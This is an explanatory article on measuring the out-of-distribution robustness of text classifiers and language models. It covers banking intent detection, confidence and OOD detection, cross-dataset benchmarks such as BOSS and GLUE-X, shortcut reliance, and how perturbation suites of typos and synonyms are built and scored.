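# How to evaluate the out-of-distribution robustness of language-processing models

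## What is there to measure when the data shifts?

Out-of-distribution robustness is how reliable a machine learning model stays on data that differ from its training data. For models that process language, the difference can be as small as a typing error or a new writing style, or as large as a request that the model has no answer for. Researchers developed most of the ways to measure this robustness on text classifiers, programs that assign a piece of text one label from a fixed list. A spam filter, for example, is a text classifier with two labels. Large language models, which generate text and can do many tasks from written instructions, now do much of this classification.

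A bank's chat assistant may sort each customer message into one of a fixed list of requests, called intents, so that the right procedure can start. *Efficient Intent Detection with Dual Sentence Encoders* (Casanueva, Temčinas and colleagues, 2020) introduced BANKING77, a dataset for this task with 13,083 customer queries under 77 intents. The distinctions between intents are fine. For example, "Could you assist me in finding my lost card?" belongs under a different intent from a message by someone who has found a lost card and wants to use it again. Ryt Bank in Malaysia uses a language model to sort messages into six categories (payments, past transactions, account details, spending insights, general questions and small talk) for more than 50,000 users, as described in *Banking Done Right* (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025).

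To build a classifier, engineers collect messages, have people label them, and divide the collection in two. The classifier learns from the training data. The test data stay aside until the end, and accuracy is the share of test messages that get the right label. The best classifier that Casanueva and colleagues trained reached just under 94% on BANKING77. (Some of the dataset's labels are in dispute, according to *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (2024), so even a faultless reader of the messages would probably not score 100%.)

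Whether the 94% carries over to next month's customers depends on an assumption behind most evaluation in language processing. As Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, training and test examples are usually assumed to be independent and identically distributed, meaning that they are separate draws from the same source of text. Shuffling a dataset and splitting it in two makes this roughly true, but it can also make the two halves unrealistically alike, because near-duplicates written by one person can land in both. To avoid this, Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019) kept all of each crowd worker's messages on the same side of the split when they built the dataset CLINC150 for *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*.

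Data are in-distribution (ID) when they come from the same source and the same set of classes as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) otherwise. Whether a message is OOD therefore depends on the training set. Ryt Bank's developers trained their classifier on about 100,000 examples full of slang, typos and mixed languages, and they give "tsfr 200 to bank acc" as an example. That message is ordinary for their classifier, but its spelling makes it OOD for a classifier trained only on tidy English. Any claim that a message is OOD must also say in what respect it differs from the training data.

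### How a classifier arrives at a confidence

A typical classifier works in two steps. An encoder, usually a network that has already learned from large amounts of general text, turns the message into a list of numbers. A final layer turns those numbers into one score per class, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities. With 77 classes and scores z₁ to z₇₇, the probability of class k is

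pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z₇₇)).

Suppose the list has only three classes, "card lost", "failed top-up" and "card not working", and the classifier gives them scores of 4, 2 and 1 for a message. The exponentials of these scores are about 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The classifier outputs the most probable class, "card lost". Its confidence is the probability of that class, 0.84, also called the maximum softmax probability (MSP).

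Softmax probabilities add up to one over the listed classes, so no probability is left for "none of these". They also depend only on the differences between scores. Scores of 6, 4 and 3 give the top class a probability of 0.84, and so do scores of −6, −8 and −9. A message that scores poorly for every class can therefore get the same confidence as one that scores well.

This arithmetic does not guarantee that a confidence of 0.84 means an 84% chance of being right. Hendrycks and Gimpel, in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016), warned that the number is misleading when viewed in isolation, since wrongly classified and OOD inputs can receive high values too. In *Are Pre-trained Transformers Robust in Intent Classification?* (2021), Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues took a message about improving a credit score, a request that was not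 on the classifier's list, and blanked out three words, leaving "i'd … to make my … … better". A classifier built on RoBERTa, a widely used encoder, classified what remained as a request to change a credit limit, with a confidence of 0.86.

Confidence is less clearly defined for a large language model, which receives instructions, the list of labels and the message, and then writes a label as ordinary text. Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026), in *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, tested 41 downloadable models of up to 9 billion parameters in this way, and used the probability of the generated text as an approximate confidence. The average gap between confidence and actual accuracy was 0.066 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 0.768 for SmolLM2-1.7B-Instruct, whose confidence was far too high. Even inflated confidence may be useful for detecting unfamiliar text,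 since it only needs to be reliably lower for unfamiliar text than for familiar text.

### Three things that can happen to the assistant

**A known request arrives in the style of a new source.** The bank trained its assistant on messages from its app and now connects it to email. People who would have typed four words on a phone write two polite paragraphs, but their requests still match intents on the assistant's list. *HINT3* (Arora, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2020) shows the size of the effect in practice for the chatbots of a mattress seller, a fitness-supplement shop and a gaming site. Experts imitating customers wrote the training messages, while the test messages were the first lines that real users sent over 15 days. On requests with a listed intent, the best of five systems scored 73.5%, 84.0% and 66.5% for the three businesses, compared with over 90% in earlier work on crowdsourced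 datasets. All four chatbot platforms in the comparison mistook the price question "Ergo 7272 inches price?" for a question about product features.

Style cannot fully explain that gap. The training sets were small (328 to 600 messages), and the human annotators agreed with one another on only 73 to 80% of the test messages, so some of the "errors" are on messages that people would also disagree about.

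**A known request arrives with typos or synonyms.** The source stays the same but the wording changes. *On the Robustness of Intent Classification and Slot Labeling* (Sengupta, Krone and Mansour, 2021) identifies seven common kinds of variation in the traffic of working dialogue systems: misspellings, synonyms, abbreviations, paraphrases, changed word forms, capitalisation and punctuation. For example, "book a flight" becomes "book a flite" or "reserve a flight". These variations lowered the intent accuracy of a classifier built on the encoder BERT by 13.5% on average.

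Newer and larger models still have this problem, but to widely varying degrees. Ganesh and colleagues added random typos to 500 requests from a voice-assistant dataset. Among the 28 models with reasonable accuracy on the clean requests, the typos reduced accuracy by 1.3 to 25.9 percentage points, whereas putting everything in lower case did not reduce it. The model with the highest clean accuracy lost 11.7 points. They drew the typos only once, so the exact order of the models could change on a second draw, but the spread looks too wide for chance alone. A bank that picked its model by clean accuracy would have learned little about how well it handles hurried typing.

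**Users may send requests that the system does not support.** Larson and colleagues regard this as inevitable because users do not know which requests the engineers planned for. In their example, a personal-finance assistant classifies an unsupported question as a supported one and gives an unrelated answer. A fallback reply saying that the assistant cannot help would be better. In their tests, a BERT classifier labelled 96.2% of supported requests correctly, but with a confidence cut-off it detected only 52.3% of unsupported ones.

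How hard an unlisted request is to detect depends largely on how closely it resembles the listed ones. A question about a football score is easy to tell from banking business, and Ryt Bank's list has a small-talk category for it. A message about a card swallowed by a cash machine is harder to detect if the bank never listed that problem, because nearly every word also occurs in listed requests. Zhang and colleagues compared the two situations on the banking questions of CLINC150. Confidence on unlisted banking requests was close to confidence on listed ones, and higher than on requests unrelated to banking.

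### Background shift and semantic shift

*Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (Arora, Huang and He, 2021) provides a common vocabulary for these cases. It distinguishes semantic features of a text, which help decide the label, from background features, which don't depend on the label. For a classifier that separates praise from blame in film reviews, "best" and "beautifully" are semantic features, and "movie" is a background feature. If the classifier is then used on book reviews, "book" replaces "movie", but the words of praise stay much the same. This is called background shift, in which the style, topic or source of the text changes while the labels still apply.

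In semantic shift the features that decide the label change. The plainest case is an input from a class that the classifier never saw, and their example is a system for booking flights that receives a request for meal vouchers. Both shifts often occur together, and Arora, Huang and He name a case after whichever is more prominent. (They also give the distinction a formal version, which predicts what kind of detector will notice which shift.)

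The email customer is a clear case of background shift, and the swallowed card of semantic shift. Typos are harder to classify. Arora, Huang and He count spelling errors as background shift because they have nothing to do with what determines the label. Li, Liu and colleagues, in *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models*, count character edits as semantic shift when they produce words that the model has never seen. Both views are reasonable. In "tsfr 200 to bank acc", the damaged word is the one that marks the message as a payment, so a model that has never seen that spelling loses a semantic feature. But the typo doesn't change the correct label, since a bank clerk would still file the message under payments.

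Even after a semantic shift, an input may still have a correct label on the list. Arora, Huang and He apply the term to film reviews whose verdicts annotators had reversed with as few edits as possible, and each edited review is still either positive or negative. When choosing a measurement, whether the list still contains a correct label therefore matters more than the name of the shift.

### Generalising and detecting

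Hendrycks and colleagues use this distinction to divide OOD robustness into generalisation and detection. When the labels still apply, a model should generalise, meaning that it should keep giving the right answer. When an input belongs to no known class, there is no right answer, and the model should detect this so that the system can abstain or do something cautious, such as passing the customer to a member of staff.

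Accuracy suits the first ability: we compare the share of right answers on the shifted data with the share on ID data. It is useless for the second, because every label the assistant could assign to the swallowed card is wrong, so good and bad models alike have zero accuracy. We can instead examine whether the model's outputs differ between familiar and unfamiliar messages. A detector gives each input an anomaly score, which is higher for inputs more likely to be OOD. Hendrycks and colleagues use the negative of the confidence, so a message with confidence 0.40 scores −0.40 and ranks as more suspicious than one with confidence 0.84, which scores −0.84. In use, the bank would set a threshold and flag every message that scores above it. The evaluation measures how well the scores separate OOD from ID inputs, usually with AUROC, the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random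 ID one.

A model can stay accurate on shifted data but be poor at detecting inputs that don't belong to its task, so accuracy alone doesn't show that it is robust. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a RoBERTa classifier on SST-2, a set of short film reviews by critics. Its accuracy fell only modestly, from 95.6% on the SST-2 test reviews to 92.8% on long amateur reviews from the website IMDb. They also gave an SST-2 classifier of this type sentences from a translation dataset, which are not reviews. A detection threshold low enough to catch 95% of those sentences would also have flagged 65% of the genuine film reviews.

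The reverse mistake is to require a model to detect shifted data when it only needs to generalise to it. If the assistant handles emails as well as it handles app messages, the bank should want it to have high confidence on the emails, and poor separation between the two sources is not a defect.

The table sets out which protocol goes with which change.

| What reaches the assistant | Kind of shift | Protocol | Measure |
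|---|---|---|---|
| A listed request in the style of a new source | Background | Train on one source, test on another | Accuracy, against accuracy on the training source |
| A listed request with typos or synonyms | Usually classed as background; disputed for typos | Perturbation suite: fixed rules alter the test messages | Accuracy before and after the alteration |
| A request on no list | Semantic | Held-out classes: leave some classes out of training and use them only at test time | Separation of anomaly scores, usually as AUROC |

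## Does the model stay accurate on text from a new source?

The usual way to check whether a model generalises to a new source is a cross-dataset test. Researchers train a model on one dataset and measure its accuracy on that dataset's test data. Then, with no further training, they test it on a dataset for the same task from another source. The main result is the drop in accuracy, which is the ID accuracy minus the OOD accuracy. A model that scores 90% on its original source and 81% on the new one has dropped by 9 percentage points. Some researchers divide the drop by the ID accuracy and would call this a 10% loss.

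In most of these tests, the researchers start with a model pretrained on general text, such as BERT, and fine-tune it, which means training it further on labelled examples.

### Where the pairs of datasets come from

One way to make a pair is to split one dataset by its metadata, such as each text's topic or publisher. Another is to match two datasets that different people built for the same task. Hendrycks and colleagues did both in 2020. They split Yelp restaurant reviews by cuisine and Amazon reviews by product category, and they paired the film reviews in SST-2 with those in IMDb.

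Many of the metadata splits had little effect on performance. RoBERTa never lost more than 2.2 points when it moved from one cuisine to another. MNLI is a dataset for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A BERT model trained on MNLI's telephone conversations scored 81.4% on those, 82.3% on letters and 80.8% on face-to-face conversations. On Amazon reviews, BERT did well when it moved between types of clothing, but poorly when it moved from baby clothes to music.

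When the source changed more sharply, pretrained models lost less accuracy than older ones. An LSTM, which reads text word by word and here had only its word representations pretrained, fell from 89.9% on IMDb to 63.7% on SST-2, while RoBERTa fell from 94.3% to 91.0%. Larger versions of BERT did not have smaller drops than the base version, but RoBERTa, which was pretrained on more text, was more robust than BERT.

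A drop can also mean that the new dataset is harder. The same experiments included ReCoRD, a set of questions about news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. BERT trained on the CNN part answered 53.2% of CNN questions correctly and 46.7% of Daily Mail questions, a difference of 6.5 points. BERT trained on the Daily Mail part also did better on CNN (51.8%) than on the Daily Mail (48.2%), which suggests that the Daily Mail questions are harder. A fairer comparison keeps the test set fixed and changes the training set. On Daily Mail questions, BERT scored 48.2% when trained on the Daily Mail and 46.7% when trained on CNN, so the change of source lowered accuracy by about 1.5 points. Most cross-dataset results don't include this check, which requires training data from both sources.

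### How BOSS chooses its test sets

Yuan, Chen and colleagues objected in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP* (2023) that researchers had been choosing test sets by popularity. Their benchmark, BOSS, covers five tasks, each with one training dataset and three OOD test sets. They explain how they chose the datasets using the example of sentiment analysis, where the model must label a text positive, negative or neutral. They left out datasets from before the 2010s, which they considered largely solved, and had seven candidates left.

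The training set should be large and varied, so that the model has a fair chance to learn the task itself. IMDb and a set of product reviews called DSC have no neutral class, so a model couldn't learn that label from them. SST (the source of SST-2, here with a neutral class) and SemEval, a set of tweets, have fewer than 10,000 examples per class. Amazon reviews were chosen because they cover 29 product categories and are more diverse than Yelp's. The final training set has 10,000 reviews for each label.

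To measure how similar two datasets are, Yuan and colleagues used a model called SimCSE to turn each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. They averaged the embeddings in each dataset and calculated the cosine similarity between the averages, on a scale where 100 means that they point in the same direction. SST and IMDb scored 84.62, the third-highest of the 21 possible pairs. Both consist of film reviews, so their subject matter is much the same. This was a standard pair for testing robustness in sentiment analysis, and the similarity helps explain why RoBERTa lost only about three points when moved from either dataset to the other. BOSS takes at most one dataset from each kind of source.

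Finally, Yuan and colleagues trained T5-large, a pretrained model with about 740 million parameters, on the Amazon reviews and tested it on every candidate dataset. For each kind of source, they favoured the dataset with the largest drop in accuracy.

| Test set | Texts | Similarity to Amazon | Accuracy of T5-large (%) | In BOSS? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Product reviews | 100 | 90.94 | Training source |
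| DSC | Product reviews | 86.02 | 95.63 | No |
| IMDb | Film reviews | 36.67 | 92.69 | No |
| Yelp | Reviews of businesses | 49.22 | 89.25 | No |
| SST | Sentences from film reviews | 33.70 | 75.16 | Yes |
| SemEval | Tweets | 24.74 | 49.90 | Yes |
| DynaSent | Sentences selected or written to be hard for models | 57.30 | 47.38 | Yes |

The table shows that embedding similarity is a poor guide to difficulty. DynaSent is closer to Amazon than IMDb is, yet T5-large loses more than 43 points on DynaSent and none on IMDb. DynaSent and Yelp are the most similar pair, at 88.99, but the accuracies on them are 42 points apart. An average embedding probably reflects mostly what the texts are about. DynaSent is difficult because it was built from sentences that were hard for models, and then from new ones that people wrote to fool a model. Choosing text for its difficulty is quite different from the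 shift that occurs when a bank's customers move from an app to email.

### Does the selection decide the result?

A benchmark built from datasets on which a model failed is bound to show poor results. T5-large averages 57.5% on the three selected sentiment datasets, more than 33 points below its score on Amazon, but 92.5% on the three rejected ones, slightly above its Amazon score. The same trained model therefore looks fragile or perfectly robust depending on which three datasets we use.

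Yuan and colleagues deliberately chose hard test sets for BOSS, because an easy benchmark overestimates robustness and soon stops showing progress. Hard sets are useful for finding weaknesses or comparing methods for fixing them, but the average drop on BOSS doesn't estimate how far performance would fall on a typical new source. A bank that wants to know how well its classifier will do on email needs a sample of labelled emails.

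Some of the drop may also come from the labels. Yuan and colleagues reduced Amazon's five star ratings to three classes by keeping only the reviews with one, three or five stars. They also removed the mildly positive and mildly negative sentences from SST, but they did not filter the SemEval tweets this way. Mildly positive tweets therefore have no counterpart in the training data. "Neutral" may also differ in meaning, since a three-star review often mixes praise with complaints, while a neutral tweet may express no opinion. IMDb has no neutral reviews, so part of the gap between 92.69% on IMDb and 75.16% on SST may reflect the missing class.

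One way to estimate how much of a model's drop comes from the test sets is to give people the same task. *GLUE-X* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) did this with 15 OOD test sets across eight tasks. Annotators saw instructions and a few examples from the original dataset, then labelled 1,000 texts from each OOD test set. Human performance fell from 87.10 on the original data to 80.14, while the best fine-tuned model, ELECTRA-large, fell from 89.18 to 74.62. People presumably lose points because the texts are harder or the labels follow other conventions. If so, roughly half of the model's 14.6-point drop could have the same causes. The estimate is rough because some of the human scores were still provisional and the tasks differ a lot. On the new sources, the model did better than the annotators on sentiment (94.67 against 92.36) but far worse on judging grammaticality (37.85 against 58.98).

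Two other BOSS results make it seem unlikely that labelling differences account for most of the 43-point drop. First, OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo, given only written instructions, scored 74.46% on DynaSent and 68.33% on SemEval, far above the fine-tuned T5-large. An ordinary understanding of the label names was evidently enough for most of these texts. Second, if unfamiliar conventions were the main obstacle, examples from the target dataset should help much more than examples from Amazon. Switching from Amazon examples to target examples raised accuracy only from 77.18% to 79.10% on DynaSent and from 65.26% to 66.79% on SemEval. Neither result is conclusive, because a few examples cannot convey every detail of a convention and the model may have seen these public datasets in pretraining.

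The opposite fault is a test that nearly any good model passes. In *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023) collected 101 pairs of training and test sets used to study robustness from 177 papers dated 2020 to 2022. They fine-tuned 19 models, from 60 million to 13 billion parameters, and averaged three training runs for each. On 14 of the pairs, at least one model scored over 90% on text from its training source and lost no more than 3 points on text from the new source. Even a small model was enough for most of these pairs. Gupta and colleagues conclude that more research on these 14 pairs is unlikely to teach much about robustness.

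Passing the test still suggests that a model can be deployed across that particular change of source, but such a pair of sources can't be used to distinguish a fairly robust model from a very robust one.

Other pairs remained difficult, including almost all those for checking claims against evidence and for recognising paraphrases. All the pairs with OOD accuracy below 44% used challenge sets, which people design to be hard for models. Gupta and colleagues warn that these sets may not represent ordinary changes such as a new genre, and the same warning applies to DynaSent. They also found that Mistral-7B, when given a few examples in its prompt instead of being fine-tuned, had similar accuracy on old and new sources for some pairs, but both accuracies were low, so looking only at the drop would be misleading.

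### Does higher ID accuracy bring higher OOD accuracy?

If a higher score on in-distribution (ID) text reliably meant a higher score on out-of-distribution (OOD) text, a developer could simply pick the model with the best ID score. Yuan and colleagues examined this by varying model size, the number of training steps, the number of training examples and the share of parameters that training could change. They plotted each model's OOD score against its ID score and found three main patterns.

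**A straight rising line** was the most common pattern. It appeared for sentiment analysis, finding names in text and most of the tests on toxic comments. Its slope is less than one, so each point gained on the training source brings less than a point on the new one. If each point brings half a point, a model that improves from 70% to 90% on the training source gains 10 points on the new one, but its drop between the two sources also grows by 10 points. The better model has the larger drop, which is a good reason not to rank models by their drops alone.

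**A rising line with a bend** appeared in extractive question answering, where the model copies its answer from a passage. OOD scores improved slowly at first and then much faster. Yuan and colleagues suggest that models first learn superficial patterns that work only in the training dataset and later learn the task more fully. A developer who stops training when the ID score begins to level off could miss much of the OOD improvement.

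**A V shape** appeared mainly in natural language inference. As ID accuracy rose, OOD accuracy first fell and then recovered. The proposed explanation is that models of moderate ability get better at a distracting task, such as spotting words that two sentences share, before they learn to ignore it. The evidence for this is weaker than the shape suggests, because accuracy on the new dataset in the main example stays between about 28% and 38%, close to what guessing among three labels would give.

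One pair fitted none of these patterns. When a model trained to recognise toxic comments was more accurate on ID data, it was less accurate on comments that an automated attack had altered with typos and distracting sentences.

GLUE-X also shows a roughly linear relation on most tasks, with an inverse relation on one paraphrase dataset. Comparisons between different kinds of model need extra care. In experiments by Hendrycks and colleagues, BERT and an LSTM were both trained on IMDb reviews. BERT scored half a point higher than the LSTM on IMDb (91.8% vs. 91.3%), but almost eight points higher on SST-2 (87.6% vs. 79.9%).

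### Fine-tuned models against prompted ones

A developer can fine-tune a small model on the available data, or prompt a large general model with instructions and perhaps some examples. Yuan and colleagues compared the two approaches and concluded that fine-tuned models are better on ID data, and large prompted models on most OOD data. On Amazon, the ID dataset, fine-tuned T5-large scored 90.94% and gpt-3.5-turbo, with Amazon examples in its prompt, scored 87.75%. On the OOD dataset DynaSent, T5-large scored 47.38% and gpt-3.5-turbo 77.18%. On SST, also OOD, both scored about 75%.

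This comparison is biased against the fine-tuned model, at least for sentiment, because Yuan and colleagues chose the test sets based on the same T5-large scores it uses. On IMDb or Yelp, which they rejected, a prompted model would have had little room to score higher. The conclusion also doesn't hold for every task. On an OOD test of finding names in Reuters news stories, the fine-tuned model scored 69.10 and gpt-3.5-turbo scored 57.02.

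Newer evidence is mixed. *Small LLMs for Medical NLP* (2026), an evaluation on Italian medical text, supports the view that larger models do better. It reports that training helped models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters on six datasets they had not trained on, but much less than on the ones they had. They still did worse than Qwen3-32B, a far larger model that received only four examples in its prompt.

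That result compares models of different sizes, so it cannot show whether fine-tuning itself harms robustness. Testing this requires the same model to learn from the same examples through both fine-tuning and in-context learning. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2026) does this with 18 models of up to 13 billion parameters. It argues that earlier studies disagree partly because they used unequal conditions, such as comparing models of different sizes or stopping fine-tuning after one pass through the data.

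Ghosh and colleagues mainly test on artificial languages, whose strings follow explicit grammar rules, so it is clear which strings are ID. Fine-tuning was better than prompting on the training language. On other languages the two methods did equally well, and both succeeded only when the new language was close to the training language. On MNLI, which uses real English sentences, fine-tuning was better on OOD data too. Ghosh and colleagues suspect that the results differ because natural datasets have looser boundaries and models have already seen them. Results on meaningless strings also may not carry over to English. Either way, their experiments don't support the idea that prompting is inherently more robust than fine-tuning.

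### Do these tests reveal shortcuts?

A model can reach high accuracy by relying on a shortcut, a pattern that usually gives the right answer in the training data but isn't part of the task. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Natural Language Processing* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a question that asks for a date, about a passage that contains only one. The model can return that date without understanding the question, but it will have no reliable way to choose when a passage contains two. Researchers often assume that a dataset from another source will reveal such shortcuts.

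In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption for question answering. They took five of the most downloaded models trained only on SQuAD, a standard dataset of questions about Wikipedia passages, and trained several more themselves. They ranked all the models by accuracy on five other datasets that earlier studies had used as OOD tests.

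They then made a separate ranking of the models by their reliance on five known shortcuts, such as picking an answer that appears near words from the question. For each shortcut, they divided SQuAD's validation questions into those it can solve and those it can't, and calculated the relative fall in accuracy from the first group to the second. If a model answers 80% of the first group correctly and 60% of the second, its reliance is 25%.

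They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share put in opposite orders. A value of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they have no relation.

| Ranking by accuracy on | Agreement with the shortcut ranking (τ) |
|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 |
| NewsQA | 0.75 |
| SQuAD validation data (ID) | 0.70 |
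| SearchQA | 0.25 |
| Natural Questions | 0.09 |

If there are no ties, a τ of 0.70 means the rankings agree on 85% of pairs, and a τ of 0.09 means they agree on about 55%, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Ordinary ID accuracy was therefore a much better guide to shortcut reliance than accuracy on SearchQA or Natural Questions. Rankings that mostly agree can still differ on which model is best. Choosing the model with the highest accuracy on NewsQA or Natural Questions could mean choosing one with a 23% higher average reliance on shortcuts.

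This is partly because datasets from different sources can share shortcuts. When Štefánik and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large on each dataset in turn, every model relied on some of the same shortcuts. The average reliance was 3.17% after training on SQuAD and over 15% after training on TriviaQA or SearchQA. A shortcut that works in both the training and the test data raises both scores, so reliance on it doesn't show up as a drop. Yet TriviaQA was the best test for shortcuts, even though models trained on it relied on them so heavily. Štefánik and colleagues found no dataset property that explains this, though they suspect that the unusual formats of SearchQA and Natural Questions distort the rankings on those two datasets.

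The study covers few models and only known shortcuts. It also uses SQuAD's own validation questions to measure reliance on those shortcuts, which may make the ID ranking look better than it is. These limits make the small differences near the top of the table unimportant, but they explain little of the gap between 0.81 and 0.09.

Kannangara and Dutta (2026), in *Do Student LLMs Inherit OOD Robustness?*, show that the drop in a small model's score on text from a new source still depends heavily on the task. They studied distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one. On sentiment classification, a distilled version of DeBERTa, an encoder related to BERT, scored 92.73% on SST-2 and 91.39% on Yelp, a drop of 1.34 points. On question answering, its score fell from 70.64 on SQuAD-v2 to 39.47 on NewsQA and 28.23 on Natural Questions. A distilled Qwen2.5 model did worse on NewsQA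 (16.43) than on Natural Questions (40.89), so testing on only one of these two datasets would have given a poor picture of either model.

Kannangara and Dutta attribute the large drops in question answering to shortcuts. The near-zero agreement that Štefánik and colleagues found for Natural Questions makes this doubtful for that dataset, and the labels may again be part of the cause. SQuAD-v2 includes questions that the passage doesn't answer, and a model that has learned to give no answer to these may do so too often on other datasets. When Kannangara and Dutta also trained the DeBERTa model on reworded examples, giving more weight to those where the larger model's answers stayed stable, its score on Natural Questions rose to 52.06, but its score on SQuAD-v2, the original source, fell by 19 points to 51.40. The drop between the two datasets therefore disappeared partly because the model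 did worse on SQuAD-v2.

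## How is a perturbation suite built and scored?

When accuracy falls on a new dataset, the cause may be the new source or harder questions. A perturbation suite separates the two by keeping the questions the same. Evaluators alter the spelling or wording of the test messages by fixed rules, then run the same model on both versions. If the model sorts "my card hasn't arrived" correctly and "my card hasn't arrvied" incorrectly, the typo caused the error, provided that the model always gives the same answer to the same text.

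### The alterations

For *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations* (2021), Moradi and Samwald wrote seven rules that alter characters and seven that alter words. The table shows each rule applied to the message "When does my new card arrive at this address?"

| Rule | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Character insertion | Adds a random character inside a word | my new carfd |
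| Character deletion | Removes a character from inside a word | does my new card arive |
| Replacement | Puts a neighbouring key in place of a character | my new csrd |
| Swap | Exchanges two adjacent characters | my new crad |
| Character repetition | Doubles a character | my new carrd |
| Common misspelling | Uses an error from Wikipedia's list of frequent misspellings | at this adress |
| Letter case | Switches the case of the first letter or the whole word | my new CARD |
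| Word deletion | Removes a random word | When does my card arrive |
| Word repetition | Doubles a random word | my my new card |
| Synonym | Takes a replacement from the dictionary database WordNet | When does my new card come |
| Negation | Adds or removes a "not" | When does my new card not arrive |
| Verb number | Exchanges singular and plural | When do my new card arrive |
| Verb tense | Exchanges present and past | When did my new card arrive |
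| Word order | Shuffles a few consecutive words | When does new my card arrive |

Rules that pick letters at random produce many errors that people rarely make. To make a suite more realistic, Zhao, Liu and colleagues built a typo generator based on the keyboard layouts of 12 languages (*Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, 2025). It chooses a word with a probability proportional to the square root of its length, so a nine-letter word is 1.5 times as likely to get a typo as a four-letter word. It more often places typos towards the middle or end of the word, and swaps two letters only if a touch typist would type them with different hands. On average, English-speaking judges found 10 of 15 sentences from this generator natural, compared with about 5 of 15 from one that did not use the keyboard layout.

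How the typos are generated can change the score a great deal. With typos in 70% of the words, Gemma-3-4B scored 38.8 on mathematical word problems when the typos were keyboard-based, 12.0 when they were naive, and 16.4 when Zhao and colleagues inserted errors from Wikipedia's edit history instead. Some of the Wikipedia errors replace a word with one of a different meaning, which may explain part of the drop, but the keyboard-based typos could also be milder than real ones. With typos in 10% of the words, the two realistic methods gave nearly the same score, 53.8 and 53.3, while the naive typos gave 46.9.

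Other languages need their own rules. French writers in a hurry drop apostrophes ("jai" for "j'ai") and accents ("ecole" for "école"), so in *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested both, along with typos based on the French keyboard layout. They excluded edits that produced another word, such as "d'eux" (of them) becoming "deux" (two), and left all numbers unchanged.

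### How strong should the alterations be?

One way to set a perturbation's strength is to fix the number of alterations per text, which Moradi and Samwald varied from one to four. The same number is much harsher on short texts, because one altered word is 14% of a seven-word question but 0.5% of a 200-word review.

Percentages avoid this, but their severity depends on the unit they count. *Are Large Language Models Really Robust to Word-Level Perturbations?* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2023) uses three levels that alter 10%, 20% and 33% of a sentence. At the 10% level, its example "what is the meaning of veronica in english?" becomes "what ismthe meaning of vejonica in engligh?", which damages four of the eight words. At 33% it begins "wuhitatf isop the cmemaningc", which many people would struggle to read. If a suite alters each character with a probability of 5%, about 23% of five-letter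 words contain at least one error (1 − 0.95⁵), so altering 5% of characters is several times harsher than altering 5% of words.

Altering each word with a fixed probability also leaves some texts unchanged. Zheng and Saparov (2023), in *Noisy Exemplars Make Large Language Models More Robust*, gave each eligible word a 10% chance of a typo. A message with eight eligible words then has a 43% chance of staying unchanged (0.9⁸), which dilutes the measured effect. For synonyms, they doubled the probability to 20% to alter a similar number of words in both tests, since only nouns and verbs were eligible.

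Yu and colleagues nested their two perturbation strengths, so the stronger version of each text keeps every alteration in the weaker version and adds at least one more. Any further fall in accuracy must then come from the added alterations. If the alterations were drawn independently for each version, accuracy could also differ because one draw happened to change a more important word.

A rule should also change at least some of the test texts. When Ganesh and colleagues put voice-assistant requests in lower case, the drop in accuracy was 0.0 points for each of the 28 models they compared, whereas removing punctuation moved accuracy slightly up or down. An exact zero for so many models suggests that the requests were already in lower case. If so, the test doesn't measure how the models handle capital letters. Reporting the share of texts that each rule changed would expose such cases.

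### Scoring the answers

Suppose the bank tests its assistant on five messages and alters each one in four ways. The table shows the assistant's answers, with the wrong ones in bold.

| Correct intent | Original | Typo | Synonym | Repeated word | Word order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost card | Lost card | Lost card | Lost card | Lost card | Lost card |
| Top-up | Top-up | **Fee** | Top-up | Top-up | Top-up |
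| Fee | Fee | Fee | **Limit** | Fee | Fee |
| PIN | PIN | PIN | PIN | PIN | PIN |
| Limit | **Fee** | Limit | **Fee** | **Fee** | **PIN** |

**Accuracy drop** is calculated as in a cross-dataset test. The assistant gets 4 of the 5 original messages right (80%) and 15 of the 20 altered ones (75%), so the drop is 5 percentage points.

**Relative drop** is the absolute drop divided by the original accuracy. A 5-point drop from 80% is a relative drop of 5 / 80 = 6.25%, while the same drop from 40% is 12.5%. Papers often write both absolute and relative drops with a per cent sign, so readers have to check which one is meant.

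**Flip rate** is the share of altered messages whose answer differs from the answer to the original. Four of the 20 answers differ, or 20%. Those four include the typo that turned a wrong answer into a right one and the new word order that turned one wrong answer into another. Some researchers count only flips from right to wrong. By that count, of the 16 altered messages whose original the assistant got right, 2 got a wrong answer, or 12.5%.

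**Worst-case accuracy** is the share of messages for which the assistant gets every version right. Only the lost-card and PIN messages qualify, so it is 40% here.

The accuracy drop can hide changed answers, as the typo column shows. Accuracy is 80% before and after, but one answer became wrong and another became right. That correction doesn't help the customer whose top-up request now opens the procedure for fees. Worst-case accuracy can fall but never rise as alterations are added to the suite. If each alteration independently made 5% of answers wrong, 81% of messages would stay correct under all the alterations in a suite of four, but only 29% would in a suite of 24. Worst-case figures are therefore comparable only between suites with the same number and kind of alterations.

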